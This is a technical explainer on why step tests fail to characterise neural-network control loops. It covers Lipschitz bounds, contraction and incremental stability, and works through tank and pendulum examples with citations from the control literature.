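# Lipschitz, contraction and incremental stability constraints on neural control policies

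## Why a few step tests describe a linear loop but not a learned one

Control engineers try to keep a quantity, such as the level in a tank or the temperature of a reactor, near a target value called the setpoint. The machine or process being controlled is called the plant. A controller reads measurements from the plant and computes an action, such as a valve opening, that moves the quantity back towards the setpoint after a disturbance. Each action changes the plant and therefore the next measurement, so engineers analyse the plant and controller together as one system, the closed loop.

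A control policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions. In industry it is mostly a short formula. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds up terms for the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, still dominates the regulation of process variables. Researchers now also train neural networks as policies, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy through trial and reward. A neural policy, or learned controller, can represent control rules that no PID formula can. Lipschitz bounds, contraction and incremental stability are mathematical constraints that researchers place on such a policy, or on the closed loop around it, to keep its behaviour predictable in untested conditions.

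Engineers usually check a controller with a step test, in which they make a sudden, sustained change in setpoint or disturbance and record how the closed loop responds. For example, an operator raises the setpoint of a tank from 50 to 55 per cent, holds it there and watches the level. FBSwiki's *Linear Systems*, a web companion to a control textbook, lists the usual measurements: the final value, the rise time from 10 to 90 per cent of that value, the overshoot, and the settling time, after which the output stays within 5 per cent of the final value. An engineer can learn nearly everything about how a linear loop responds from a few such tests, but much less about how a loop with a neural policy responds.

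### One step response gives every response

A system is linear if it obeys superposition, meaning that the response to a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of the separate responses. For example, doubling the input doubles the output. A system is time-invariant if delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Åström and Murray build a recipe from these two properties in their textbook chapter *Linear Systems*. Take any input r that moves in jumps. It is a pile of steps, one of height r(0) at time 0, another of height r(1) − r(0) at time 1, and so on. Write H(t) for the response to a single step of height 1. Time invariance means that a later step produces the same curve, shifted, and superposition allows the engineer to scale the shifted curves and add them:

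y(t) = r(0)·H(t) + [r(1) − r(0)]·H(t − 1) + [r(2) − r(1)]·H(t − 2) + …

A smoothly varying input is the limit of smaller and smaller jumps, so the recipe covers that case too. One recorded curve determines the response to any input whatever, provided the loop starts at rest. (If it doesn't, the response to the initial state comes on top.)

A small loop shows the arithmetic. Let the output y follow the setpoint r according to

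y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + 0.2·r(t)

Start at y(0) = 0 and set r = 1. The gap to the setpoint is 1 − y(t), and one step later it is 1 − 0.8·y(t) − 0.2, which equals 0.8·(1 − y(t)). So the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at every step, and the unit step response is

H(t) = 1 − 0.8^t

The output reads 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on, and it comes within 5 per cent of its final value after 14 steps.

Suppose the setpoint jumps up by 5 at t = 0 and drops by 3 at t = 10. We can calculate the response from H(t) without running another test. Up to t = 10 it is 5·H(t), which reaches 4.46. After that it is 5·H(t) − 3·H(t − 10), which at t = 15 gives 4.82 − 2.02, or about 2.81, falling toward a final value of 2. Stepping through the original equation gives the same value at t = 15.

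Superposition also means that the size of a step doesn't affect whether a linear loop is stable, which matters more for safety than being able to draw the response curve. If a step of 1 settles, a step of 100 settles too, in the same 14 time steps, and if a step of 100 diverges, so does a step of 0.01.

### What limits the prediction even for linear loops

No real plant is exactly linear or exactly time-invariant, and step tests have known blind spots even where the linear model is good.

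Saturation is the most familiar nonlinearity. A valve, for example, can open only so far. Suppose a controller halves the error at each step, but the valve can correct at most 1 unit per step. An error of 2 goes 2, 1, 0.5, as designed. Superposition then predicts 6, 3, 1.5 for an error of 6, but the real loop goes 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5. This loop still reduces the error, only more slowly than predicted. A controller with an integral term can do worse and overshoot, because the accumulated error keeps growing while the valve is at its limit. Åström and Murray include an exercise on a saturating loop of this kind, with steps of 1, 2 and 3, both with and without a remedy for the overshoot.

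A test can also end too soon. A linear system's response to its initial state is a weighted sum of modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate, and a slow mode with a small weight is easy to miss. For example, if a loop's step response is 0.9·(1 − 0.8^t) + 0.1·(1 − 0.995^t), then after 30 steps the output is 0.91 and changes by less than 0.001 per step. An operator could reasonably consider that settled, but the output would keep rising slowly toward 1.0 for several hundred more steps.

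Some modes do not appear in the recorded response. In an example from the same textbook, the plant has the transfer function P(s) = 1/(s − a) and the controller has C(s) = k(s − a)/s. The factor (s − a) cancels, and the response to a setpoint change is k/(s + k), a first-order curve. The response to a disturbance at the plant's input keeps the factor, so if a is positive, a small disturbance can make the output grow without limit. On a real plant some disturbance would eventually start this growth, but a short test could end before that happened. Engineers therefore need a few step tests rather than one. They have to step the disturbance as well as the setpoint, and record the control action as well as the output.

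A step response also goes out of date as the plant drifts, for example when heat exchangers foul and valves wear. If the factor 0.8 in the small loop has become 0.9 (and 0.2 has become 0.1), the output at t = 10 after a step of 5 is 3.26, but the old curve predicts 4.46.

An engineer knows where to look for each of these problems. The actuator's data sheet lists its limits, the physics of the plant roughly indicates its slowest mode, and a yearly retest catches most drift. A neural policy, however, adds a nonlinearity that no data sheet describes.

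### A policy that passes its tests and then fails

Let e be the level error in a tank, meaning level minus setpoint in some convenient unit, and let it follow

e(t+1) = e(t) + π(e(t)) + d(t)

Here π is the policy, which sets how much the valve adds or removes in one time step, and d is a disturbance such as an unplanned inflow.

With a linear policy, π(e) = −k·e, and no disturbance, the error is multiplied by 1 − k at each step, so the loop is stable exactly when k lies between 0 and 2. The error halves at each step when k = 0.5, but it is multiplied by −1.5 when k = 2.5, because the valve overcorrects by more than the original error. Even a step test of size 0.01 would reveal this instability in a linear loop, because the error would grow.

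Suppose instead that training has produced a policy with slope −0.5 for errors up to 1 in either direction and slope −2.5 beyond:

- π(e) = −0.5·e when e lies between −1 and 1
- π(e) = −2.5·e + 2 when e is above 1
- π(e) = −2.5·e − 2 when e is below −1

The piecewise function is continuous. A neural network can reproduce it exactly with four rectified linear units, the standard building block that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

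Lowering the setpoint by 3 puts the error at 3, and likewise for other sizes. With no disturbance the loop then does this:

| Step size | Error at successive time steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | settles |
| 3 | 3, −2.5, 1.75, −0.625, −0.3125 | settles |
| 4 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | cycles for ever |
| 5 | 5, −5.5, 6.25, −7.375 | diverges |

The boundary is exactly 4. If an error has size E, well outside the gentle band, the next error has size 1.5·E − 2, which is smaller than E only when E is below 4.

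An engineer who tested steps of 1 and 3 and checked only whether the loop settled would have had no warning. A more careful engineer might notice that the response to 3 is not three times the response to 1, which would be 3, 1.5, 0.75. That comparison is easy and worth making, and here it would show that the loop is nonlinear, but not where it fails or whether it fails at all. A policy that kept its gentle slope up to 3.5 and then became steep would pass even this comparison.

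The learned loop's response to a small disturbance also fails to predict its response to a larger one. With a constant inflow of d = 0.4, the error settles at 0.8. If the loop were linear, superposition would make the error settle at 4 when the inflow is five times as large, at d = 2. Instead, the error eventually alternates between about 0.57 and 2.29.

Training can produce steep policies. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several reinforcement-learning algorithms on an industrial control benchmark. One of them, deep deterministic policy gradient, learned a "bang-bang" policy, which jumps between extreme actions, and the system overshot and oscillated without ever reaching a steady state. Another algorithm's policy converged smoothly to the setpoint, but only in its best runs. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) likewise note in *Recurrent Equilibrium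 Networks* that the known sensitivity of neural networks to small input changes can extend to control policies. This evidence does not establish how often training produces a policy that, like the tank policy, is gentle wherever the engineers tested it and steep just outside. The oscillation in the benchmark was plainly visible. The tank policy is a constructed example, and it proves that passing the tests does not rule out the failure.

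### Definitions that compare two trajectories

Ruling out different behavior from a learned loop under untested conditions requires a guarantee that covers those conditions, and the useful guarantees compare two inputs or two trajectories.

The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the smallest L for which

|π(a) − π(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for all inputs a and b

If a policy has Lipschitz constant L, two inputs a distance r apart produce outputs at most L times r apart. For the tank policy, L is 2.5, but tests with errors up to 1 would give an estimate of 0.5. A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on L and may be much larger than L. L describes only the policy, not the plant or how the system changes over time.

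Finite gain describes a system that turns an input signal u into an output signal y. In discrete time the system has finite gain if some number γ satisfies

Σ|y(t)|² ≤ γ²·Σ|u(t)|² for every input signal u

so that the output's total size stays below a fixed multiple of the input's, with both measured from one reference condition, normally rest at zero. Waitman, Massioni and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems*, give the same definition in continuous time, with integrals for sums, and set beside it the incremental version:

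Σ|y_a(t) − y_b(t)|² ≤ γ²·Σ|u_a(t) − u_b(t)|² for every pair of input signals

Here both runs start from the same initial state. The smallest such γ is the incremental gain, which limits how far two outputs can differ for a given difference between their inputs. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this gain is also a Lipschitz constant, that of the map from whole input signals to whole output signals.

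Finite gain and incremental gain can differ widely. For example, a memoryless component might output 0 for inputs up to 1, rise linearly to 1 as the input goes from 1 to 1.1, and stay at 1 after that. Its output is never more than 0.91 times its input, so its finite gain is 0.91. Its incremental gain is 10, because on the ramp a change of 0.01 in the input changes the output by 0.1. Comparing only the sizes of the input and output would not reveal this sensitivity.

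Contraction concerns the internal state x. Revay and colleagues call a system contracting if there are constants K > 0 and α, at least 0 and below 1, with

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ K·α^t·|x_a(0) − x_b(0)|

for any two starting states under the same input signal. Any two trajectories under the same inputs approach each other exponentially. The factor α is the contraction rate, and K leaves room for a temporary widening before the approach sets in. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) puts it more memorably: such a system "forgets" its initial condition. The loop y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + 0.2·r(t) is contracting with K = 1 and α = 0.8, since the setpoint term drops out when one trajectory is subtracted from another. The tank loop with the two-slope policy is not contracting for any K and α. One trajectory can rest at 0 while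 another swings between 4 and −4, and they stay 4 apart for ever.

Incremental stability is the family name for properties that compare any two trajectories, where ordinary stability compares one trajectory with one equilibrium. A general form, which appears in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems*, allows both the starting states and the inputs to differ:

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ β(|x_a(0) − x_b(0)|, t) + g(largest |u_a − u_b| so far)

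The function β decays to zero with time and g grows from zero with the difference in inputs, so trajectories with similar inputs end up close together. When the inputs are equal and β decays exponentially, this condition is contraction.

Incremental gain describes a system's input-output behavior, contraction describes the behavior of its internal state, and neither property automatically implies the other. Waitman and colleagues prove that a finite incremental gain implies a form of incremental stability if inputs can reach every state and the state can be determined from the outputs. They also prove that the converse requires further regularity conditions. Designers tend to require both properties. For example, the learned robot controller in *BoBDeLaN* (2026) contains a contracting network that has memory and a prescribed incremental gain.

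### Why linear theory could ignore the difference

For a linear system P, superposition gives P(u) − P(v) = P(u − v) (*The Singular Angle of Nonlinear Systems*, 2021), so the difference between two responses is the response to the difference between the inputs. A bound on the size of every response therefore also bounds every difference, and finite gain and incremental gain are equal. Stability and incremental stability also coincide, because the difference between two trajectories under the same input is a trajectory with no input, which decays if the system is stable. Guiver (2024), in *Passivity theorems for input-to-state stability of forced Lur'e inclusions and equations*, attributes the coincidence to superposition and adds that it fails in general for nonlinear systems.

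A few step tests don't describe a learned loop because the difference between two responses of a nonlinear system is generally not a response of that system to any input. In the tank loop with d = 2, an error that starts at exactly 1.6 stays there, because the policy removes exactly 2 units, while an error that starts at 0 ends up alternating between 0.57 and 2.29. The two trajectories never meet, even though they receive the same input. Yet with no disturbance the same loop settles from every starting error below 4, so it would pass an ordinary stability analysis around zero for that range.

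According to *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021), George Zames introduced the incremental gain in his dissertation because a nonlinear system's amplification depends on its input. *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (2022) reports that incremental analysis then led the field in the 1960s and 1970s, before giving way in the 1980s and 1990s to the study of stability around one equilibrium. *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) observed that most design methods still guaranteed only ordinary stability.

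Engineers have since met the consequences outside neural networks, in linear parameter-varying (LPV) control, which treats a nonlinear plant as a linear one whose coefficients shift with a measured quantity. Designers long certified these controllers using ordinary stability or finite gain. Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems*, examine LPV loops that oscillate under a constant disturbance even though they include an integral term, which is meant to remove constant errors. *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) reports that a finite-gain design can oscillate when it has to follow a setpoint or reject a disturbance, while an incremental design does both in a simulated position-control problem. *Nonlinear Tracking and Rejection using Linear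 Parameter-Varying Control* (2021) shows the same contrast in laboratory experiments. Researchers chose these cases to exhibit the failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. They do show that careful designs with a stability certificate can fail this way, even on nonlinearities much milder than a neural network.

### The question and four answers

If a learned policy or its closed loop meets one of these incremental conditions, how much of the extrapolation that engineers use for linear loops is valid? There are four answers in the literature.

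One answer is to bound the policy's Lipschitz constant, so that the action cannot change sharply between a tested measurement and an untested one nearby. A more demanding answer is to make the whole closed loop, including the plant, contracting, which rules out the cycling and divergence of the tank example. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) studies incremental stability and a weaker property, "universal shifted stability", which requires the system to be stable around each equilibrium that a constant input can produce but does not compare every pair of trajectories. A designer may also prove a property only for the region in which the plant will operate. The last answer is to keep the policy's structure simple and test it directly, instead of putting effort into a guarantee. Bloor and colleagues, for example, embed the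 PID formula inside the policy network, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*.

Advocates of Lipschitz, contraction and incremental stability constraints disagree mainly about how far plant test results extrapolate under each guarantee and how much each guarantee reduces control performance.

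## The case for bounding the policy's Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant describes only the policy, so a designer can prove a bound on it without a plant model or experiments, and the proof stays valid when the plant drifts. Contraction of the closed loop depends on both the plant and the policy, so a proof of contraction is only as reliable as the plant model it uses.

The bound also covers inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose the policy in the tank loop has a Lipschitz bound of 0.5, and an engineer has recorded the valve action at errors of 3 and 4. At an error of 3.5, the action must lie within 0.25 of both recorded values. In general, if neighbouring tests are a distance h apart and the bound is L, the action at any input between them lies within L·h/2 of a recorded one. This works best for policies with few inputs, because testing ten values of each measurement takes ten tests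 for one measurement but a million for six.

A small bound also rules out abrupt changes of action. Sensor noise of size 0.1 moves the valve by at most 0.1·L, and a bang-bang policy is impossible. In the tank loop, an error that alternates for ever between two values a and b requires the actions at a and b to differ by exactly 2·|a − b|. A bound below 2 therefore excludes every such alternation, whatever its size and whatever the constant inflow, including both of those that the two-slope policy produced. (The number 2 comes from the tank's equation, so this last conclusion does need some knowledge of the plant.)

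### The pendulum study

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) give an early test of the idea in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*. They trained neural policies to swing a simulated pendulum up and hold it upright, with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre. The reward at each time step was −(α² + 0.1·α̇² + 0.001·u²), where α is the angle from upright, α̇ its rate of change and u the torque. They compared ordinary networks with similarly sized networks whose layers enforce a Lipschitz bound, training ten of each kind from different random starting weights.

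Under normal conditions, the unconstrained policy earned a test reward of −153, and a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned −157, about 3 per cent worse. When Barbara and colleagues delayed the measurements by 0.1 seconds, the unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but the bounded one could. They also used an optimisation program with access to the simulator to search for the measurement errors, of size at most 0.11, that would reduce the reward most. Under this attack, the unconstrained policy again failed to hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded policy kept it up with minor oscillations.

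The unconstrained policy switches from full torque one way to full torque the other across a sharp boundary. This is optimal when measurements are perfect. If the measurement is 0.1 seconds old, however, the pendulum may already have crossed the boundary, and the motor then pushes at full torque in the wrong direction. The bounded policy passes through intermediate torques, so the same measurement error produces a smaller error in the action.

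The bound can be too small. Robustness improved steadily as the bound decreased, but policies with a bound of 3 performed worse than the others and were the only ones that did not reach roughly the same final reward in training. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the swing-up task, whose best policy is known to be non-smooth, so a tight enough bound may exclude every good policy.

This is good evidence that a bound can help, but it comes from one simulated plant. The study also leaves open whether a bound does better than the usual alternative, training an ordinary network on perturbed measurements. The bound alone did not prove that the pendulum would stay up, although it did in simulations under the conditions the team tried.

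For policies that copy recorded actions, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) relates the Lipschitz constant to how much performance a policy can lose when someone perturbs its observations by a limited amount. The theorem assumes that the plant and the reward are also Lipschitz. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) place a Lipschitz-bounded network inside a contracting model with memory, so that a policy that remembers past measurements can also have a Lipschitz bound.

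### How to enforce the bound

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with two layers (Wang and Manchester, 2023, *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*). Designers therefore use an upper bound, and the simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

A standard layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b and applies an activation function to each component. The constant b shifts all points equally and so leaves distances alone. The matrix stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Common activation functions, such as the rectified linear unit, never stretch distances. If one layer at most doubles a distance and the next at most triples it, the two together increase it at most sixfold, and so for K layers

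Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖

To build a network with a bound of γ, a designer can make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases a distance, and scale the result by γ. Training adjusts a free matrix, and a formula converts that matrix into one that satisfies the constraint. Barbara and colleagues compare four such layers:

- Spectral normalisation divides the free matrix A by its norm: W = A/‖A‖.
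- The almost-orthogonal layer rescales each column separately: W = A·D, where D is diagonal with entries D_ii = (Σ_j |AᵀA|_ij)^(−1/2).
- The Cayley layer takes a free square matrix P, forms S = P − Pᵀ, and uses W = (I − S)(I + S)^(−1). This W is always orthogonal, so it preserves every distance.
- The Sandwich layer places the activation function σ between two matrices: g(x) = √2·Aᵀ·Ψ·σ(√2·Ψ^(−1)·B·x + b). Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and a version of the Cayley formula produces A and B such that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

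The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) illustrates how the first three differ. It scales distances by 1.62 in one direction and by 0.62 in another. Spectral normalisation divides both factors by 1.62, giving 1 and 0.38. The almost-orthogonal formula gives 1 and 0.41, and the Cayley formula gives 1 and 1, a quarter-turn rotation. All three results are 1-Lipschitz, but spectral normalisation and the almost-orthogonal formula shrink one direction. If the shrunken directions line up across five spectrally normalised layers like this one, less than 1 per cent of the signal in that direction remains.

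A designer can train all four layers with ordinary gradient descent, and the network satisfies the bound throughout training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, adds that a designer can compute the final W once and store it, after which the policy runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

The proven bound can still fail in software because programs usually estimate ‖A‖ by the power method, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly and approaches the true norm from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is too small, dividing by it leaves W slightly too large, and the network exceeds its stated bound. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above. For a control policy with a few dozen units per layer, a designer can also compute the singular values directly after training.

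Gradient penalties are a different approach that does not certify a bound. The designer adds a term to the training objective that grows with the policy's sensitivity to its input. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) reports that, for policies that sample actions from a learned distribution, this term is usually the size of the gradient of log π(a|o), the log-probability of action a, with respect to the observation o. It also notes that humanoid researchers have used the method mainly to reduce oscillation. Training weighs the penalty against the reward, so it may accept a steep policy where steepness raises the reward. The penalty also applies only at observations that occur during training. If the errors in training never exceed 1, the steep part of the two-slope tank policy adds nothing to the penalty. A designer can still get a valid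 bound by multiplying the layer norms of the finished network, but nothing in the training keeps that bound small.

### Why a loose bound wastes capacity

The product of layer norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with two rectified linear units can compute max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which equals x, so its true constant is 1. But each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it allows for both units passing on a change in x at the same time, when one of them is always off. Ten copies of this network in sequence still compute x, but the product of their layer norms is 1,024.

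A loose bound matters because the designer constrains the bound rather than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a plant can tolerate a policy slope of 10. If the designer limits the bound to 10 and the bound is twice the true constant, the trained policy's slope can't exceed 5, which rules out acceptable policies with slopes between 5 and 10. Raising the limit to 20 would allow them, but the certificate would then guarantee only that the slope is at most 20, which is more than the plant can tolerate.

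Wang and Manchester measured the effect by fitting networks to a square wave. The wave jumps, so a good fit uses all the slope that the constraint allows. They searched each trained network for its steepest point and divided that slope by the imposed bound:

| Layer | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal | 77.2% | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
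| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.0% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the steepest slope found in the almost-orthogonal network was only about 4.8. This is a lower limit, because a search can miss the steepest point. Each layer reached at least 99 per cent of its own bound, so the gap came from multiplying the layers' bounds together.

The Sandwich layer avoids most of this loss because its formula accounts for the activation functions and how neighbouring layers fit together. In one of the Sandwich networks with a proven bound of 1, the product of the layer norms was 65.9. Wang and Manchester also prove that their construction can produce every network that satisfies the tightest bound currently computable in reasonable time. The choice of layer also had a large effect on performance in the Atari Pong half of the 2024 study.

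Even a perfectly tight global bound is a single number for the whole input range. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single constant suits every region, so a global constraint can exclude the best policy. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) finds that bounds computed around one state are often much tighter than the global product. However, a local bound doesn't cover every untested input, which was part of the appeal of bounding the constant globally.

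### What the bound leaves open in the closed loop

A smooth policy does not necessarily make a stable loop. Take two errors a and b in the tank loop with the same disturbance. After one step, the difference between them is (a − b) + (π(a) − π(b)), which can be as large as (1 + L)·|a − b|. With L = 0.5, the difference may grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and after 20 steps it may be 1.5^20, or about 3,300, times its initial size. Two errors that start 0.01 apart could end up about 33 apart without violating the bound.

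This limit is not merely pessimistic, since some policies reach it. The policy π(e) = +0.5·e has the same Lipschitz constant as π(e) = −0.5·e, but it opens the valve when it should close it, and the error grows by half at every step. Any step test would expose that mistake. The following policy is harder to catch:

- π(e) = −0.5·e for errors from 0 to 1
- π(e) = 0.5·e − 1 for errors from 1 to 2
- π(e) = 0 for errors above 2

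Negative errors mirror these values. The policy corrects normally up to 1, eases off, and does nothing beyond 2. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, a fifth of that of the two-slope policy. With no disturbance the loop does this:

| Step size | Error at successive time steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | settles |
| 1.9 | 1.9, 1.85, 1.78, 1.66, 1.49, 1.24, 0.86, 0.43 | settles slowly |
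| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never settles |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | never settles |

A step passes if and only if it is below 2. A steady inflow can also make the policy fail. With an inflow of 0.4, the error settles at 0.8. But the policy's largest correction is 0.5, so an inflow of 0.6 raises the level without limit, even from an error of 0.

The bound does help the engineer draw conclusions about some untested errors. Suppose the engineer has tested errors up to 1 and recorded an action of −0.5 at an error of 1. With a bound of 0.5, the action at any error e between 1 and 2 must lie between −0.5·e and 0.5·e − 1. All actions in this range are negative and none overcorrects, so anyone who knows the tank's equation can conclude that all errors below 2 will settle. The smooth policy above corrects as weakly as the bound and that one test allow. To conclude anything about errors above 2, the engineer needs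 information beyond the bound.

### Guarantees from a stabilising expert

That information can come from a controller that already works. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) trains a policy to imitate an expert controller's recorded actions, subject to a Lipschitz bound α, and proves that the resulting closed loop stays near the expert's behaviour.

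The proof has two parts. The first limits how far the learned action can be from the expert's anywhere in a chosen region. Let x be an untested state and let the nearest recorded state be a distance δ away. Between the two, the learned action changes by at most α·δ and the expert's by at most α\*·δ, where α\* is the expert's own Lipschitz constant. Adding the training error at the recorded state gives

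largest action error ε ≤ (α + α\*)·δ + training error

If both Lipschitz constants are 0.5 and no state is more than δ = 0.2 from a recorded one, ε is at most 0.2 plus the training error. More demonstrations make δ smaller, but without a Lipschitz bound on the learned policy, no number of recorded states would limit the error at states between them.

The second part puts this error into the loop. Suppose the expert multiplies the distance from the target by at most ρ at each step, with ρ below 1, and an action error of 1 moves the next state by at most ℓ. Measurement errors of size ζ add at most α·ζ to the action error. If the state is within r of the target, then after one step it is within ρ·r + ℓ·(ε + α·ζ). It therefore remains in the region of radius r as long as

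ℓ·(ε + α·ζ) ≤ (1 − ρ)·r

and it eventually comes within about ℓ·(ε + α·ζ)/(1 − ρ) of the target. In the tank loop, take π(e) = −0.5·e as the expert, so that ρ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1. With ε = 0.3, α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.2, the error ends up no larger than 0.8.

The guarantee weakens as ε grows. Over errors up to 5, the smooth policy that stops correcting differs from this expert by as much as 2.5. The condition just holds, but the theorem then guarantees only that the error will stay within 5. This is consistent with the policy's behavior, since a step of 5 leaves the error at exactly 5.

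Al Makdah and colleagues also make the strong assumptions that the expert is optimal for a suitably smooth and convex cost, that it stabilises the plant, and that the demonstrations start from states spread over the whole region. Their experiments show a trade-off between tracking accuracy and robustness to measurement error. The expert for a simulated vehicle had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51, and a policy with α = 1 reproduced it exactly. A policy with α = 0.1 tracked its path less well, but errors in the state measurements barely affected it.

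*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a much more negative result. It constructs families of problems in which the plant is stable and both the plant and the expert are smooth, yet every method that returns a simple, smooth policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. The two results are compatible because this one assumes a small error only on the states that the expert visits, while Al Makdah and colleagues assume a small error everywhere in the region. A designer who has demonstrations only from normal operation can rely only on the first, weaker assumption.

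### The small-gain reply

Advocates of Lipschitz bounds can also answer the expansion problem with the incremental small-gain condition, which needs one number from the plant instead of an expert. If the plant has incremental gain γ and the policy has Lipschitz bound L, the condition is

γ·L < 1

Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, give a short proof that the loop has exactly one response to each input when γ·L < 1. In one pass around the loop, the plant multiplies the difference between any two candidate signals by at most γ and the policy multiplies it by at most L, so the difference shrinks. Repeated passes bring all candidates to a single signal. *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* bounds the closed loop's incremental gain by γ/(1 − γ·L).

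*Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) applied the ordinary small-gain condition to neural policies. The method scales each layer to a chosen norm and requires the product of those norms, multiplied by the gain of a linear plant, to stay below 1. The same calculation establishes the incremental condition, because the product of the norms limits differences between actions as well as their sizes, and a linear plant's incremental gain equals its ordinary gain.

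A leaking tank shows how strict the condition is. Suppose e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + π(e(t)) + d(t). A sustained inflow of 1 raises the level by 2 when there is no controller, so the tank's incremental gain is 2 and the policy's Lipschitz bound L must be below 0.5. With L = 0.4, the closed loop's incremental gain is at most 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, five times the gain with no controller. This guarantee is weak because a Lipschitz bound does not depend on the sign of the action. The harmful policy +0.4·e produces a gain of 10 and the sensible policy −0.4·e produces about 1.1, but both have the same Lipschitz constant. The condition can therefore certify that a policy will not destabilise a stable plant, but not that the policy improves anything.

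The inequality must also be strict. Chaffey and colleagues give an example with a product of exactly 1, built from the function −arctan, in which the closed loop has no finite incremental gain. In that loop, an input of 0.001 changes the output by about 0.14, and the ratio of output change to input grows without limit as the input shrinks.

No policy can satisfy γ·L < 1 for the original tank, which does not leak, because no finite γ exists for it. If one unit of liquid is added in a single time step and there is no controller, the error stays at 1 forever. The input has a total size of 1, but the sum of the squared errors is infinite. Even π(e) = −0.5·e fails the condition, although it halves the error at every step. Many plants accumulate their inputs in this way, including tanks, batteries and the position of any vehicle. Takase and colleagues list their method's strictness and its need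 for a finite plant gain as limitations, and they propose a second method that certifies stability only in a region.

A designer can get round the problem by closing a simple loop first. Write the policy as π(e) = −e + φ(e), where −e is a fixed linear controller and φ is the learned part. The tank equation becomes

e(t+1) = φ(e(t)) + d(t)

The tank and the linear controller together now have an incremental gain of 1, so φ may have any Lipschitz bound below 1. The slope of the whole policy then lies between −2 and 0, the range in which a linear policy is stable. Both failing tank policies violate the bound on φ, whose slope is −1.5 in the policy that overcorrects and reaches 1.5 in the one that stops correcting. Youla-REN, a method for adding a learned system to an existing stabilising controller, uses a more general form of this idea.

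Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map, e + π(e), requires the plant's equation, so the certificate depends on that equation's accuracy. If the real valve delivers twice the modeled flow, a policy slope of −1.5 acts like −3, and each error becomes −2 times the one before.

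## The case for making the whole closed loop contracting

The plant and the policy together determine whether the level in a tank settles. Some researchers therefore constrain the closed loop, even though the proof then relies on a plant model. Vincent Fromion and Gérard Scorletti have argued for this approach since the late 1990s. Patrick Koelewijn and Roland Tóth have developed design methods for it, and Ian Manchester's group has applied it to neural controllers.

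An incremental property directly compares the trajectory recorded in a plant test with one produced under an untested condition, which an ordinary stability proof does not do. *The weighted incremental norm approach* (2001), by Fromion, Monaco and Normand-Cyrot, argues that a bound on the incremental gain covers the usual linear requirements, such as robust stability, as well as uncertain starting states and steady behaviour under constant or periodic inputs, two problems specific to nonlinear plants.

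### What contraction guarantees in the tank loop

In the tank loop, e(t+1) = e(t) + π(e(t)) + d(t), two errors a and b under the same inflow differ after one step by

[a + π(a)] − [b + π(b)]

If the slope of e + π(e) is between −0.8 and 0.8 everywhere, the difference between two trajectories shrinks to at most 0.8 times its previous size at every step. That slope is 1 plus the policy's slope, so the loop contracts at rate 0.8, with K = 1, when the policy's slope is between −1.8 and −0.2 everywhere.

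Unlike a Lipschitz bound, this condition depends on the sign of the action. The policy must remove between 0.2 and 1.8 units for every extra unit of error. The two-slope policy exceeds the upper limit with its slope of −2.5, and the smooth policy that stopped correcting falls below the lower one. The condition must hold for errors of any size, so no valve of limited size can satisfy it. This is one reason some researchers settle for weaker guarantees.

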